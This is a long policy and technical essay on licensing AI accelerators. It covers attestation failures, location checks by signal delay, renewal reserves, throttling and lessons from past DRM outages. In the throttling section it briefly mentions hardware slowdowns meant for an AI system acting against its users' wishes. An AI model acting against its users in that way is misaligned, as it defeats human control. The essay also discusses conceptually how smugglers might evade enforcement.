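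Nvidia says these failures are not a security vulnerability and tells customers to update the driver. Until they do, it suggests using its notice to reassure their security teams that nobody has broken in. Today that discussion stays within one company, but under licensing the owner would have to convince the authority before the chip's allowance ran out. The authority couldn't tell a repair from tampering by the error message alone.

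When an owner replaces a whole accelerator, the new chip has its own key and device ID, which the authority has to add to its records before signing licenses for it. This would be routine work because, as O'Gara and colleagues note, owners of large clusters have to swap out failed chips periodically.

A reference value can also be missing. IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* shows that Nvidia publishes a separate reference file for each driver and firmware version. If the verifier can't obtain the right file, the GPU fails attestation even though its software is genuine. Returning to an earlier version may not be possible. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that some Hopper systems used for confidential computing cannot go back from firmware 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier.

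Certificate problems can also cause verification to fail. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists "expired" as a possible result for a certificate, though expiry is not evidence of tampering. The revocation service can also return "unknown" instead of "good" or "revoked", which a fail-closed scheme would treat as a refusal.

A change to a service's technical rules can cause a failure. In August 2025, Nvidia made an incompatible change to how software must identify itself to the revocation service. Customers using Nvidia's own tools needed version 2.6.2 or later. If the owner of a licensed chip had missed the notice, the next renewal could have failed even though nothing was wrong with the chip.

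Whether such a failure stops the chip depends partly on whether retrying helps. Suppose renewal requires the authority's server, the reference service and the revocation service, and each works 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. At least one would be down for about 26 hours a year. If those hours came as scattered short outages, a chip with two days of allowance left could retry. A repaired memory channel or a missing reference file makes every attempt fail, so the remaining allowance only gives the owner time to find the cause. These faults also tend to affect many chips at once, because owners usually install the same driver across a cluster.

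### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can pass attestation anywhere in the world, but the authority can estimate its location by timing its replies. Bills in Congress would require this kind of check for advanced chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls timing the most promising approach. Nvidia has built a version that times communication with its own servers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025).

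O'Gara and colleagues call the servers that time these replies landmarks. The chip signs each reply with its private key, so that another device can't answer for it. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has had 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most about 1,000 km from the landmark:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

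Light travels faster outside fiber, at about 300 km per millisecond. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* uses that figure to calculate the maximum distance because no signal can travel faster. At that speed, the same 10-millisecond round trip allows up to 1,500 km.

Each landmark gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. An authority usually needs to know only that the overlap contains no restricted territory, not the chip's exact position. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could take the measurement itself and report only that it is in a permitted area.

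Network delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is. Suppose a data center is 300 km from a landmark, and a restricted border is 900 km from the same landmark. A reply within 9 milliseconds shows that the chip is on the permitted side. The round trip would take 3 milliseconds over a direct fiber, but real cables take detours. If the cable is twice as long as the straight line and the equipment along it adds 2 milliseconds, the reply takes 8 milliseconds and the chip passes. If congestion adds another 2 milliseconds, the reply takes 10, and the measurement can no longer rule out that the chip is across the border.

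An authority could reasonably be strict about slow replies, because a smuggler can also cause delays. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that when the measurements can't exclude a restricted location, regulators could "assume the worst". They also list false positives, and the resulting disruption to users, as an open research question. Repeating the measurement and keeping the fastest reply removes much of the effect of congestion, but a cable's detour affects every reply, and the remedy for that is a closer landmark. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research indicating that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

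Measurements so far vary widely in precision. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* tested a rented GPU in 2026 against 11 false data center locations. The delays ruled out nine of them and were consistent with the true site, but they placed the GPU only to within a continent. One of the 169 measuring stations that responded was registered at the wrong location and would have distorted the result if the analysis hadn't discarded it. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure of about 20 miles at best from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Either precision might be enough for a data center in Iowa, but even 20 miles could be too coarse for one near a restricted border.

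### When a location check fails

Any limit on reply times will reject some honest replies. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) simulates a system that checks an accelerator through a 5G radio built into its package. On ordinary 5G, the gap between the fastest honest reply and the acceptance limit was 39.28 milliseconds, equivalent to more than 3,900 km of fiber. A low-latency form of 5G cut the gap to 2.60 milliseconds, or 260 km. The simulation covered one chip on an otherwise idle cell, while a real cell might serve hundreds or thousands.

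The time limit for replies is set so that one honest reply in 1,000 arrives too late. If each chip is checked once a day, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 100 false failures daily. An earlier design, PowerCATS, erased a chip's key after a failed check, which left the chip unable to start. At the same error rate, that design would disable about 63% of honest chips within 1,000 checks.

*5G CATS* replaces the erasure with a short-lived permission that the chip renews each time it passes a check. After a failure, the chip stops when its current permission runs out and resumes when it next passes. The system flags a chip as suspicious only if it fails at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that an honest chip would reach nine failures about once in a million sets of 1,000 checks, if the failures are independent. On a real network they often wouldn't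 be, because a few hours of connection trouble could make every chip on the same connection fail nine checks in a row.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose using the delays measured in location checks only to detect anomalies, then following up with a video call or a visit. This protects an honest owner better than automatic refusal if the chip keeps running in the meantime. If an inspector takes a month to arrive and the authority withholds weekly licenses until then, the chip stands idle for at least three weeks. If the authority keeps renewing the licenses, a smuggler can also keep using a chip for that month. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and modern technology, so long waits are plausible.

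Location checks are hardest to carry out at sites that stay disconnected for security. Staff can carry attestation reports and licenses on a storage device, but a location check measures how long a reply takes to travel, so it needs a live connection. An authority that made location a condition of renewal would have to exempt these sites, place a trusted landmark inside them or send inspectors.

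## How licenses are issued, delivered and renewed

Once the authority has verified a chip, it still has to get a signed license to that chip before the current one runs out. In Petrie's 2024 firmware design, a renewal has five stages:

1. The owner collects the device IDs of the chips and sends them to the regulator. The application may also have to state who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for.
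2. The regulator decides whether the owner may use the chips and how many licenses to issue for each one.
3. The regulator signs the licenses, each of which is valid for one chip only.
4. The regulator passes the signed licenses to the chipmaker, whose servers distribute them to owners.
5. The owner stores the license in the chip's memory, where it waits until the current one is used up.

Petrie expects software to do most of this work, but if someone mistypes a device ID, the regulator may sign a genuine license for the wrong chip. In the published sequence, the chip checks a stored license only when it starts up or when its previous license runs out, so the owner might not discover the mistake until the chip stops. The owner's software could catch it earlier by comparing the device ID in the license with the chip's own.

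Once the regulator has the device's permanent ID, a firmware license only has to travel one way, from the regulator to the device. The security blocks in Petrie's 2025 design need a message in each direction because each renewal starts with new nonces. If either message is lost, the renewal fails.

### Who decides and who delivers

Petrie thinks chipmakers probably shouldn't decide on licenses because they have a conflict of interest. For example, a chipmaker might approve a doubtful customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. But chipmakers already run servers that reach their customers, so they could deliver the licenses, and the regulator wouldn't have to build its own network. CNAS says either the manufacturer or a regulator could renew the license key. A chipmaker's reluctance to refuse customers would help lawful users stay online, but it would also weaken enforcement.

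Under Petrie's division of work, the regulator signs the licenses and the chipmaker delivers them, so the chipmaker can't approve anyone by mistake but could still fail to deliver a license. This failure is fairly easy to guard against. The signature protects a license wherever it is stored, so the regulator could give copies to several distributors or send them straight to the owner. Adding a second signing office would be a bigger step, because that office would need access to a signing key.

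*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* puts a national regulator or a treaty body in charge of both quotas and licenses. Approval could be automatic in normal conditions, but the authority would refuse a license if, for instance, the chip had moved to a prohibited country, been linked to a banned user or come under new export controls.

A large scheme could hardly work without automatic approval. If a million chips had weekly licenses and an official spent one minute on each renewal, the work would take about 16,700 hours a week, or more than 400 full-time staff. Officials would instead set rules and keep records of owners, and software would apply the rules to each chip. One wrong entry in those records could make the software refuse every chip a company owns, and the company would have to get the entry corrected before its allowance ran out.

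Several governments could also share the decision to issue a license. Petrie and colleagues describe licenses that need a signature from any one of a set of governments, from a majority or from all of them. If one signature is enough, chips can keep running when most of the signing offices are down, but a halt works only if every government stops signing. Each government might then want proof that the others have issued no licenses. Petrie and colleagues note that this is harder than proving that a license exists, because the license is its own evidence. If every government has to sign, one that doesn't reply will eventually stop the chips. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an open question for a similar proposal, in which several parties jointly approve large training runs.

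### What the authority has to approve

The harm from an outage also depends on what the license covers. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could need a license for all use or only for particular actions, such as very large training runs. Under the narrower rule, an outage would delay those runs but not interrupt a hospital's image analysis.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a much stricter system, in which a regulator must approve each workload before the chip will run it. If the regulator became unreachable, no new job could start unless the regulator had already approved it. For ordinary periodic licenses, the same paper suggests making renewal depend on whether snapshots of the chip's memory match the owner's declared record of its activity. The regulator would learn more about how the chip was used, but a gap in an honest owner's records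 could delay renewal.

An outage can restrict chips even if the authority makes no decision. In a variant described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), chips periodically send in certificates that help account for their computing, and they lose some of their functions if no confirmation of receipt comes back in time. A lost confirmation can therefore restrict a chip even if the other side has no objection to its certificates.

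### Reaching disconnected sites

Some data centers have no internet connection, usually for security. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) gives military systems, industrial controls and sensitive government installations as examples. Their chips could check licenses locally and renew them whenever a connection or a physical delivery was available. Gomes accepts that this gives up some real-time enforcement.

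With the firmware design, someone at the site sends the device IDs by email or through a web portal, and a staff member carries the returned licenses into the data center on a storage device. For later renewals, the regulator already has the IDs, so the site only needs the new licenses.

Security blocks need a round trip for each renewal, with nonces going out and licenses coming back. At about 10 kilobytes per chip, the nonces from 100,000 chips come to about one gigabyte, which fits on a memory stick. Travel time is a bigger problem than the amount of data. If a chip has seven days of allowance left when the courier leaves and the round trip takes three, the site can absorb only four more days of delay. A restart during the trip would also make the returning licenses useless if the blocks keep their nonces only while the power is on, because the blocks would generate new nonces that the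 licenses don't match.

Petrie suggests a satellite link as an emergency route for delivering licenses. It is much faster than a courier, but it suits sites that have lost their connection better than sites deliberately kept offline.

### The reserve and the enforcement delay

A lawful user's chip keeps working only if a new license arrives before the current allowance runs out, however the license is delivered. The time available depends on the reserve, b, which is the allowance left when the chip renews, and on L, the allowance that each new license adds. Both are in days here, assuming the chip runs steadily.

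Immediately after a renewal, the chip has b + L days left. It runs for L days, which brings it back down to b, and then renews again. At any moment it therefore has between b and b + L days left, which gives two results:

- every outage shorter than b is harmless to a chip that stays powered on
- a chip whose renewal the authority refuses can run for up to b + L

Suppose that b and L are both seven days. In the firmware design, the chip then always has one unused license in memory when it begins a new one. If the authority's servers fail for six days, no running chip stops. An attacker trying to stop lawful chips by taking the servers offline would have to keep them down for more than a week. But a chip stolen just after renewing can run for up to 14 days, and so can a chip whose owner the authority has decided to cut off.

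If the outage lasts longer than b, chips begin to stop. When renewals are spread evenly over time, the share that has stopped by day t is:

share stopped = (t − b) ÷ L, for t between b and b + L

By day 10, (10 − 7) ÷ 7, or about 43%, of the chips have stopped. By day 14, all of them have. The average loss by day 10 is only about 0.64 days of computing per chip, because most of the stopped chips have not been off for long. But this average understates the harm to a large training run, which needs many chips at the same time. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, about 600 would stop every hour from the start of day 8, so the run would soon use up any spare chips.

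If all the chips renew on the same night, the timing of a license server failure matters much more. The whole cluster stops a week later if the servers fail an hour before the renewals, but runs for almost two weeks if they fail an hour after. A power cut can put chips on the same schedule, because they all need new licenses when they restart.

The formula also shows that the same enforcement delay can give lawful users very different levels of protection. In each row of this table, a refused chip stops within 14 days.

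| License length (L) | Reserve at renewal (b) | Chips stopped by day 10 of an outage | Renewals per chip per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0 days | 71% | 26 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 43% | 52 |
| 1 day | 13 days | 0% | 365 |

The reserve protects users during an outage. A longer license delays enforcement further without increasing the longest outage that every chip is certain to survive. Short licenses with a large reserve are therefore best for both enforcement and outage protection, but they need many more renewals.

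### What a restart changes

These figures assume that the chip stays on. Security blocks lose their whole allowance when the power goes off, so a chip that restarts during a licensing outage stops working immediately, even if it had 13 days left. If 1% of a cluster's chips restart each day for ordinary reasons, about 7% would be off after a seven-day outage, even though the reserve was meant to last the whole week. The operator would also have to postpone any maintenance that required a restart.

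Loss of power also limits thieves, who usually have to unplug a chip to steal it. A chip with security blocks then has no allowance left, while a chip with the firmware design loses only the license in use. If it had a spare weekly license in memory, the thief could get up to seven days of computing from it. Someone who can keep the chip running, such as an owner who has lost the right to use it, could get the full 14 days.

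### What limits the length of a license

O'Gara and colleagues list the amount of use per license as an open question, since smaller amounts mean more frequent renewals. In Petrie's firmware design, the shortage of spare fuse bits for recording used licenses may settle much of it. If a chip has 100 bits and they have to last five years, that gives:

1,825 days ÷ 100 licenses ≈ 18 days per license

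A chip with one spare license could then run for up to 36 days after being refused a new one. With only ten bits, each license would have to last about six months, which is far too long to allow an emergency halt.

If the chip also restarted at random times, about once a month, each license would have to allow about four weeks of use for 100 licenses to cover five years.

Designers can make licenses much shorter by adding memory. Petrie's 2025 paper describes a version of the security block that counts its licenses instead of generating random numbers, and estimates that 2,000 bits would be enough for daily licenses over five years. Daily renewal uses 1,825 of them. The other 175 allow about 35 restarts a year, since the block needs a new license each time the power comes back.

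### The signing load

Short licenses also mean more work for the authority. The load is light in the firmware design because each chip needs only one signature per renewal. A million chips with weekly licenses would need fewer than two signatures a second.

Security blocks need far more. The figures behind Petrie's nonce calculation, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses per block per day, also give the signing load:

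1,000,000 × 1,000 × 2 ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 23,000 signatures a second

The load would be about 230,000 a second with 10,000 blocks per chip, the upper figure in Petrie's design. Weekly licenses would reduce the load with 1,000 blocks per chip to about 1,700 a second, but a chip that was refused renewal could then run for days longer.

An authority that could handle only the average load would fall behind after a large power cut. In the earlier example, restarting a cluster of 100,000 such chips takes 100 million signatures. If the authority normally signed 23,000 a second and had 10% spare capacity, it would need about 12 hours to issue them without delaying anyone else. The cluster would be waiting for licenses even though its power and network were working. O'Gara and colleagues list scaling to hundreds of thousands of chips as another open problem, and these figures suggest that scaling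 is much harder for security blocks than for firmware.

### Stockpiling

Where the chip or its owner can store licenses, the simplest protection against an outage is to keep more of them. Each spare adds L to the reserve. An owner with four spare weekly licenses per chip could get through a 28-day outage, but the chips could also run for up to 35 days after the authority decided to cut that owner off. License files cost almost nothing to store, so an owner has little reason to stop at four. Owners who fear a server failure would build up the same reserve as owners who expect to be refused, and the authority could not tell their requests apart.

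Petrie treats stockpiling licenses mainly as a weakness, because it would let owners keep using their chips after regulators had halted approvals. Under the proposed remedy, a chip would have to pass the attestation check on used licenses described earlier before the regulator issued more. The effect on lawful owners depends on what counts as a used license.

The rule against stockpiling also determines how long an outage lawful users can survive. The firmware design records a license as used when it starts, so an owner could prove on the first day of license 11 that the chip had used it, receive license 12 and keep it as a spare. With weekly licenses, this gives a reserve of seven days and an enforcement delay of up to 14 days, as in the example above. If the regulator instead waited until license 11 had run out before issuing license 12, there would be no reserve, and even a short outage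 would stop every chip whose license ended during it.

If the proof were required, renewal would also fail whenever the attestation service was down or wrongly rejected a chip. A disconnected site would have to send out a new report for each renewal, so it would lose the advantage of one-way delivery.

Petrie would also let the regulator choose how many licenses to issue per chip, balancing the burden on owners against its ability to stop chips in an emergency. Calendar expiry dates would cap stockpiles too. If every license expired 30 days after signing, no stockpile could last longer than that, however many licenses the owner had.

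Security blocks prevent owners from storing license files for later, but each accepted license still adds to the block's allowance. An owner who renewed more often than necessary could build up a large allowance on the chip, unless the authority limited how much it signed for each block. This allowance would be less useful to everyone than stored license files, because a single restart erases it.

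The possibility of an emergency halt makes the conflict worse, because a regulator can't know in advance whose chips it will need to stop. To be sure that every chip would stop within two weeks of a decision, it would have to keep b + L to 14 days or less for all owners. Lawful owners then couldn't prepare for an outage of more than two weeks, even if they had the money and storage space.

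## What a chip does when its license runs out

If the reserve runs out before a new license arrives, the harm depends on what the chip does next. It could stop, slow down, lose some of its functions or keep running for a while with a warning. The milder responses do less harm to a hospital whose renewal has failed, but they also leave a stolen chip more useful to a thief.

### Halting, slowing and warning

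The strictest response is the full halt that Petrie and CNAS propose. A halt makes the chip unusable for thieves and lawful owners alike, though an owner finds out at once. Petrie's published sequence has no step for saving unfinished work, so the owner's software has to save it before the meter reaches zero.

Chips with security blocks might not stop all at once. Each block counts its own operations, so some blocks could run out slightly before others. For a short time the chip might return wrong answers instead of none, which is worse for a weather forecaster than an error message.

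RAND's version slows the chip to 1% of its computing performance. A training run that needs 30 days at full speed would then need 3,000 days, or more than eight years. A hospital program that normally analyzes a scan in two seconds would take over three minutes, which some departments could tolerate for a day. Ten thousand stolen chips at 1% would do roughly the work of 100 licensed ones.

A chip could also lose only some of its abilities. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of restricting only memory transfers. Restricting the links between chips instead would let owners run programs that fit on one accelerator but stop them from combining thousands of accelerators to train a large model. Smugglers could still run those smaller programs too, and whether that matters depends on what the authority is trying to prevent.

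With a grace period, the chip keeps working normally for a fixed time after its license expires and warns its owner. This helps most when renewal failed because of a forgotten request or a mistyped device ID, since someone can fix it in time. But it adds to the enforcement delay. With weekly licenses and a seven-day reserve, a three-day grace period would let a chip that was refused renewal run for up to 17 days instead of 14. A warning three days before expiry would give the owner the same notice without giving a thief more computing time. The chip would also have to store a record that it had used its grace period, or the owner could start a new one by switching it off and on.

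| Response | What a lawful user keeps | What an unlawful user gains |
|---|---|---|
| Full halt | Nothing until a license arrives | Nothing |
| Fall to 1% of performance | Small or patient jobs | The work of 100 chips from every 10,000 |
| Loss of selected functions | Jobs that don't need those functions | The same jobs |
| Grace period with warnings | Full use for a limited time | Full use for the same time |

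### How much a chip can be slowed

Most of the licensing proposals don't explain how the hardware would slow itself down. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do it, but not for licensing. The mechanisms are meant to slow an AI system that might be acting against its users' wishes, without switching off the whole chip. A chip with these mechanisms would run at full speed until a detector or a signed command from a trusted authority triggered the slowdown, whereas a licensed chip slows down when no message arrives.

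The team tested the idea in a simulator set up to behave like an Nvidia A100, an older data-center GPU. They measured the two stages of a language model's work separately. Reading a prompt involves processing many words at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, while generating text happens one small piece at a time and leaves those units waiting for data much of the time. The researchers cut various resources in steps, down to one eighth of the normal level, and increased delays to as much as eight times normal.

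| Resource at its deepest cut | Speed lost when reading a prompt | Speed lost when generating text |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the L2 cache, a store of fast memory shared by the whole chip | 80% | 3% |
| Response time of the L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Rate at which the L2 cache sends data | 66% | 19% |
| Access to the small memories inside each core | 63% | 17% |
| Clock speed of the network linking the chip's parts | 87% | 59% |

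A smaller cache slows prompt reading because the chip has to keep fetching the same data from its slower main memory. Text generation barely slows down because it rarely reuses cached data. A slower cache mainly slows generation, when the chip has little other work to do while it waits for data. It has plenty while reading a prompt.

Ma and Forzani chose the first four resources in the table and left out the network clock, because slowing it affects almost everything the chip does. Each of the four changes would need at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage circuits, which is negligible on a modern GPU.

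One cut would not be enough for licensing. If an expired chip lost only most of its cache, it would read prompts at a fifth of its usual speed but still generate text at 97%. The authority would have to combine cuts, and the study found that the effects of most pairs overlap, so together they slow the chip less than their separate effects would suggest. An 80% loss is also far from RAND's 1%. At a fifth of normal speed, 10,000 stolen chips would still do the work of about 2,000, which is enough for a serious AI project.

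The team also ran six programs from scientific computing, graphics and format conversion under the same cuts. Most slowed down much less than the language models did, although restricting the memories inside the cores slowed one physics simulation considerably. Switching off whole cores slowed nearly every program. A license that limited only AI work might therefore let a weather service keep running its forecasts on chips with expired licenses, though not at full speed.

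The percentages would probably differ on newer chips, as Ma and Forzani acknowledge, and they also vary with how many requests the chip handles at once. The study also assumes that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, which is a greater problem for licensing. That assumption is reasonable if the potential attacker is an AI program running on the chip, but much less so if it is the chip's owner.

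The slowdown takes effect quickly enough. The slowest measured cut, to the size of the cache, took about 80,000 clock cycles to settle. The paper gives this as about 50 milliseconds, but at the stated 1.41 billion cycles a second it is about 57 microseconds. Both times are negligible compared with a license that lasts a week.

### Licensing that companies already sell

Nvidia already slows unlicensed GPUs, though to collect payment rather than to stop smugglers. Its virtual GPU software lets several virtual machines (simulated computers on one physical server) share a GPU. Each virtual machine normally takes a license when it starts and returns it when it shuts down, according to Nvidia's *Client Licensing User Guide*.

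The license is a lease that an administrator could set to last from 10 minutes to seven days, with a default of one day, according to the technology blog terenceluk (2021). By default, the machine tries to renew after 15% of the lease has passed. With a one-day lease, it first tries after 3.6 hours and has another 20.4 hours to succeed, so a license server can be down for most of a day before a running machine loses its lease.

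Nvidia's response to a missing license depends on the product. In release 16 of the virtual GPU software, Nvidia describes a decline in stages:

- For the first 20 minutes after starting, the machine works normally.
- After 20 minutes, the display drops to at most 15 frames a second, and programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on GPUs, slow down.
- After 24 hours, the display drops to three frames a second and CUDA stops working.

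The rule for computing workloads, including AI, is harsher. Under the current terms in Nvidia's *Licensing*, a machine that starts without a license also gets 20 minutes at full capability, but its computing performance then falls to an idle level. The same can happen to a licensed machine that loses contact with the license server and doesn't recover its license within its grace period. The machine returns to full capability as soon as it gets the license back.

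Twenty minutes is enough time to restart a license server or correct a setting, but too short to cover a long network failure. Customers who need more protection can run license servers on their own premises. According to Nvidia's licensing guide, a group can have up to nine servers, with one serving licenses and the others ready to take over. These servers don't connect to Nvidia, so the customer downloads a license file and loads it by hand. In recent versions, the file is valid for three years. Since release 15, a single disconnected machine can also use a license file stored locally.

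An AI licensing authority could run backup servers as Nvidia does, but it could hardly issue license files that last three years. Nvidia can hand over years of licenses because it knows its customers and can sue them if they cheat. For some types of installation, it has no technical enforcement and relies only on the contract. A license agreement won't deter a smuggler who has already broken export law, and the authority couldn't halt chips in an emergency if they held three years of stored licenses.

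Paying customers can also lose their licenses because of a wrong clock. According to Nvidia's *NLS client fails to acquire a license*, a machine cannot get a license if its clock differs from the server's by more than 10 minutes. The rule is meant to stop people from turning back the clock, but a common cause of the error is a computer that missed the one-hour change when daylight saving time began or ended.

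Routine maintenance can have the same result. Nvidia's *After an upgrade of the Linux graphics driver from an RPM package* describes licensed machines that lose their licenses after a driver update. The remedy is to remove and reinstall the driver. On November 5, 2026, Nvidia still listed the clock and driver faults as known issues. It also listed licenses that stay marked as in use after someone forcibly powers off a machine. If this happened to many machines at once, the customer could run out of licenses it had paid for.

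A slow machine also takes longer to diagnose than a stopped one. An employee who sees a program running slowly may blame the network, the program itself or too many users before anyone checks the license. Petrie's design at least displays an error message identifying the problem.

O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand as a commercial scheme in which customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of a chip. Ansari notes that RAND compares its own proposal with this product, but a customer who never buys an On Demand license still has a working server processor without some optional features. Under RAND's proposal, a working chip could drop to 1% of its normal capability from one day to the next. Intel's product is evidence that a chipmaker can put functions behind a license, but not that customers would accept losing nearly all of a chip they already depend on.

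### One expired chip in a large job

In a large training run, thousands of accelerators each work on part of a calculation and then exchange results before starting the next step. If one stops, the others usually have to wait or go back. Even a very reliable renewal system can therefore interrupt a large job. Suppose that 10,000 chips each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing to renew, independently of one another. The chance that at least one fails is:

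1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If each chip's renewal independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, a training run on 100,000 chips has about a 63% chance of losing at least one chip each time the licenses are renewed. With weekly licenses, a run on 10,000 chips would lose a chip to a failed renewal about once every ten weeks.

Failed license renewals would add little to the interruptions that large training runs already have. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, unexpected faults interrupted the job 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 10,000 would have about 33 interruptions a week from such faults, compared with 0.1 from licensing. Licensing would cause as many interruptions as ordinary faults only if about one in 300 renewals failed.

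Security blocks could make renewal failures much more common. If each of a chip's 1,000 blocks had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of failing to renew, the chance of at least one failure on the chip would be about 1%. A cluster of 10,000 chips would then lose about 100 at every renewal. The blocks' messages would probably travel together, so many failures would hit the same chip and fewer chips would be lost. But designers would still need to make each block's renewal far more reliable than a firmware license's to make the whole chip equally reliable.

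Slowing an expired chip instead of stopping it doesn't help when 10,000 chips have to wait for each other at every step. If a step normally takes one second, a chip running at 1% of its speed takes 100 seconds, and the other 9,999 wait for it. One throttled chip can therefore slow the whole run almost as much as throttling every chip would. The operator would still have to replace it with a spare, and a halted chip is easier to find than a slow one.

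Operators limit the damage by periodically saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model and its training state. After a failure, they replace the faulty chip and resume from the last checkpoint. If they save every hour and the failure comes at a random moment, they lose half an hour of work on average, plus the time to restart. For 10,000 chips, half an hour is 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000 at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. Saving more often reduces this loss, but each save takes time and storage.

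A chip's owner can often anticipate a license expiry, unlike a hardware fault or a power failure. If the software can read the chip's remaining allowance, it can save a checkpoint just before the chip stops and lose almost no work.

Checkpoints can't replace the missing computing, however. If the authority's servers stay down until all 10,000 chips have stopped, the model is safe in storage but the run cannot continue. Ten idle days would lose 2.4 million chip-hours, 480 times the 5,000 lost to a single failure. The 9.5% figure doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the chips fail independently. Checkpoints are also little use to a hospital or a bank that needs an answer now, because its stopped chips can't respond to requests.

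### Why web browsers chose to fail open

Browser makers faced a similar choice and decided the other way. A secure website proves its identity with a certificate issued by a certificate authority, a company or nonprofit that browsers trust to do so. If someone steals the website's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate. For years, many browsers checked for revocation by contacting the authority's server. If the server didn't respond, most browsers loaded the page anyway.

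If browsers had required an answer to every certificate check, a failure at one certificate authority would have blocked every site that used its certificates. Hotel and airport networks would have been a daily nuisance, because they often block outside traffic until the guest signs in, and the sign-in page may itself need a certificate check. The checks also slowed page loading and revealed to the certificate authority which sites people were visiting.

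As a result, the check offered little protection against the attacker it was meant to stop. To use a stolen certificate, an attacker usually has to control the victim's connection, for example by running a fake wireless network. Someone in that position can also block the revocation check, and the browser then accepts the certificate. Chrome stopped making these checks by default in 2012 and relied instead on a list of important revoked certificates that Google sent out in advance.

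A fail-open accelerator would have the same weakness, because a smuggler also controls what the chip receives. Sending out lists of banned chips in advance would not help either. Browser users want the latest list because it protects them, but a smuggler would block it.

The argument for failing open is also weaker for accelerators. A browser checking whether a certificate has been revoked needs a reply within a second or so, before the page loads, so if it failed closed, even a brief outage would lock people out. A chip with a week left on its license can wait that long for a renewal if it stays powered on.

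The web has since moved toward shorter-lived credentials. Since March 2026, new certificates for public websites can last at most 200 days, and the limit is due to fall to 47 days in 2029. A shorter lifetime limits how long a stolen certificate works, even if the browser never receives notice that it was revoked. A chip license that must be renewed works on the same principle and also depends on reliable renewal. But when a website's certificate expires, the browser usually shows a warning that the visitor can ignore. An accelerator can't let its owner ignore an expired license, because the owner may be the person the license is meant to stop.

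## What happened when earlier licensing and certificate systems failed

No authority has yet licensed accelerators on a large scale, so the closest evidence comes from software, phone networks, games and music. In the cases below, a company's servers failed, an expiry date inside the product passed, or the company closed the service for good. These are well-known failures rather than a random sample, so they show how such systems fail but not how often.

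### Servers that failed or came under attack

On Friday, August 24, 2007, the servers for Windows Genuine Advantage, Microsoft's anti-piracy check for Windows XP and Vista, began rejecting genuine copies. Microsoft's own account, *So what happened?*, attributes the failure to human error. Someone sent unfinished code to the live servers before they had received an upgrade for handling more strongly encrypted product keys.

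Staff reversed the change and restored activation of new copies within 30 minutes. They expected this to fix the separate validation service too, but it didn't, and Microsoft admitted that it lacked the monitoring to notice. Validation failed from about 3:30 p.m. Pacific time on Friday until 11:15 a.m. on Saturday, or roughly 20 hours, according to eWeek's *Vista Validation Woes Caused*. Microsoft said fewer than 12,000 systems were affected, as Computerworld's *Microsoft blames WGA meltdown on human error* (2007) reported.

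The machines kept working but lost some features, including Vista's visual effects and optional updates, and displayed a notice that the copy of Windows was not genuine. A customer in Germany commented under Microsoft's post that they had accused a son and a daughter's friend of stealing the license key, then spent two hours on the phone and online looking for a solution. The owner of an accelerator that is refused a license might also waste time looking for someone on site to blame.

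Microsoft had designed the check to fail open, so every copy would have passed if the servers were unreachable. The harm came from servers that were running but returned wrong results. Another commenter asked why Microsoft hadn't disconnected them during the repair. A licensing authority couldn't use that remedy, because a chip can't get a new license from a disconnected server. The chip would keep working only if its reserve lasted until the authority corrected the mistake and the owner's software requested a license again.

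Apple's check on Mac apps was also supposed to fail open. When a user opens an app, the Mac may ask an Apple server whether the developer's certificate is still valid. If the Mac has no internet connection, it skips the check. On November 12, 2020, the day Apple released a new version of macOS, Macs could reach the server but got no reply (Daring Fireball, 2020), so apps hung while they waited. The developer Jeff Johnson found that blocking the connection to the server fixed the problem, according to *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (Michael Tsai's blog, 2020).

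Accounts differ on how long Apple's 2020 Gatekeeper failure lasted. Engadget's *Apple's Gatekeeper issues might have slowed down your Mac earlier* puts it at about half an hour, during which some apps took minutes to open and others did not open at all. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) says many users could not launch apps for several hours, and argues that essential services should be fail-safe. Apple promised changes four days after the failure, according to the same site's *Is Apple keeping its promises over online OCSP certificate checks?* (2021).

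Apple had planned for a missing connection but not for a server that failed to respond. An accelerator with a stored license would be less exposed to this mistake, because it checks the license itself and can keep computing while the owner's software waits for the next one. A chip that needs the authority's permission each time it starts would hang as the Mac apps did.

In March 2010, the games company Ubisoft had just introduced copy protection that halted a game if it lost its connection to the company's servers. On March 7, attackers flooded those servers with traffic, disrupting *Assassin's Creed II* and *Silent Hunter 5*. Ubisoft said the attack limited service from 2:30 p.m. to 9 p.m. Paris time, according to Shacknews' *Ubisoft DRM Issues Leave Games Temporarily Unplayable for Some*.

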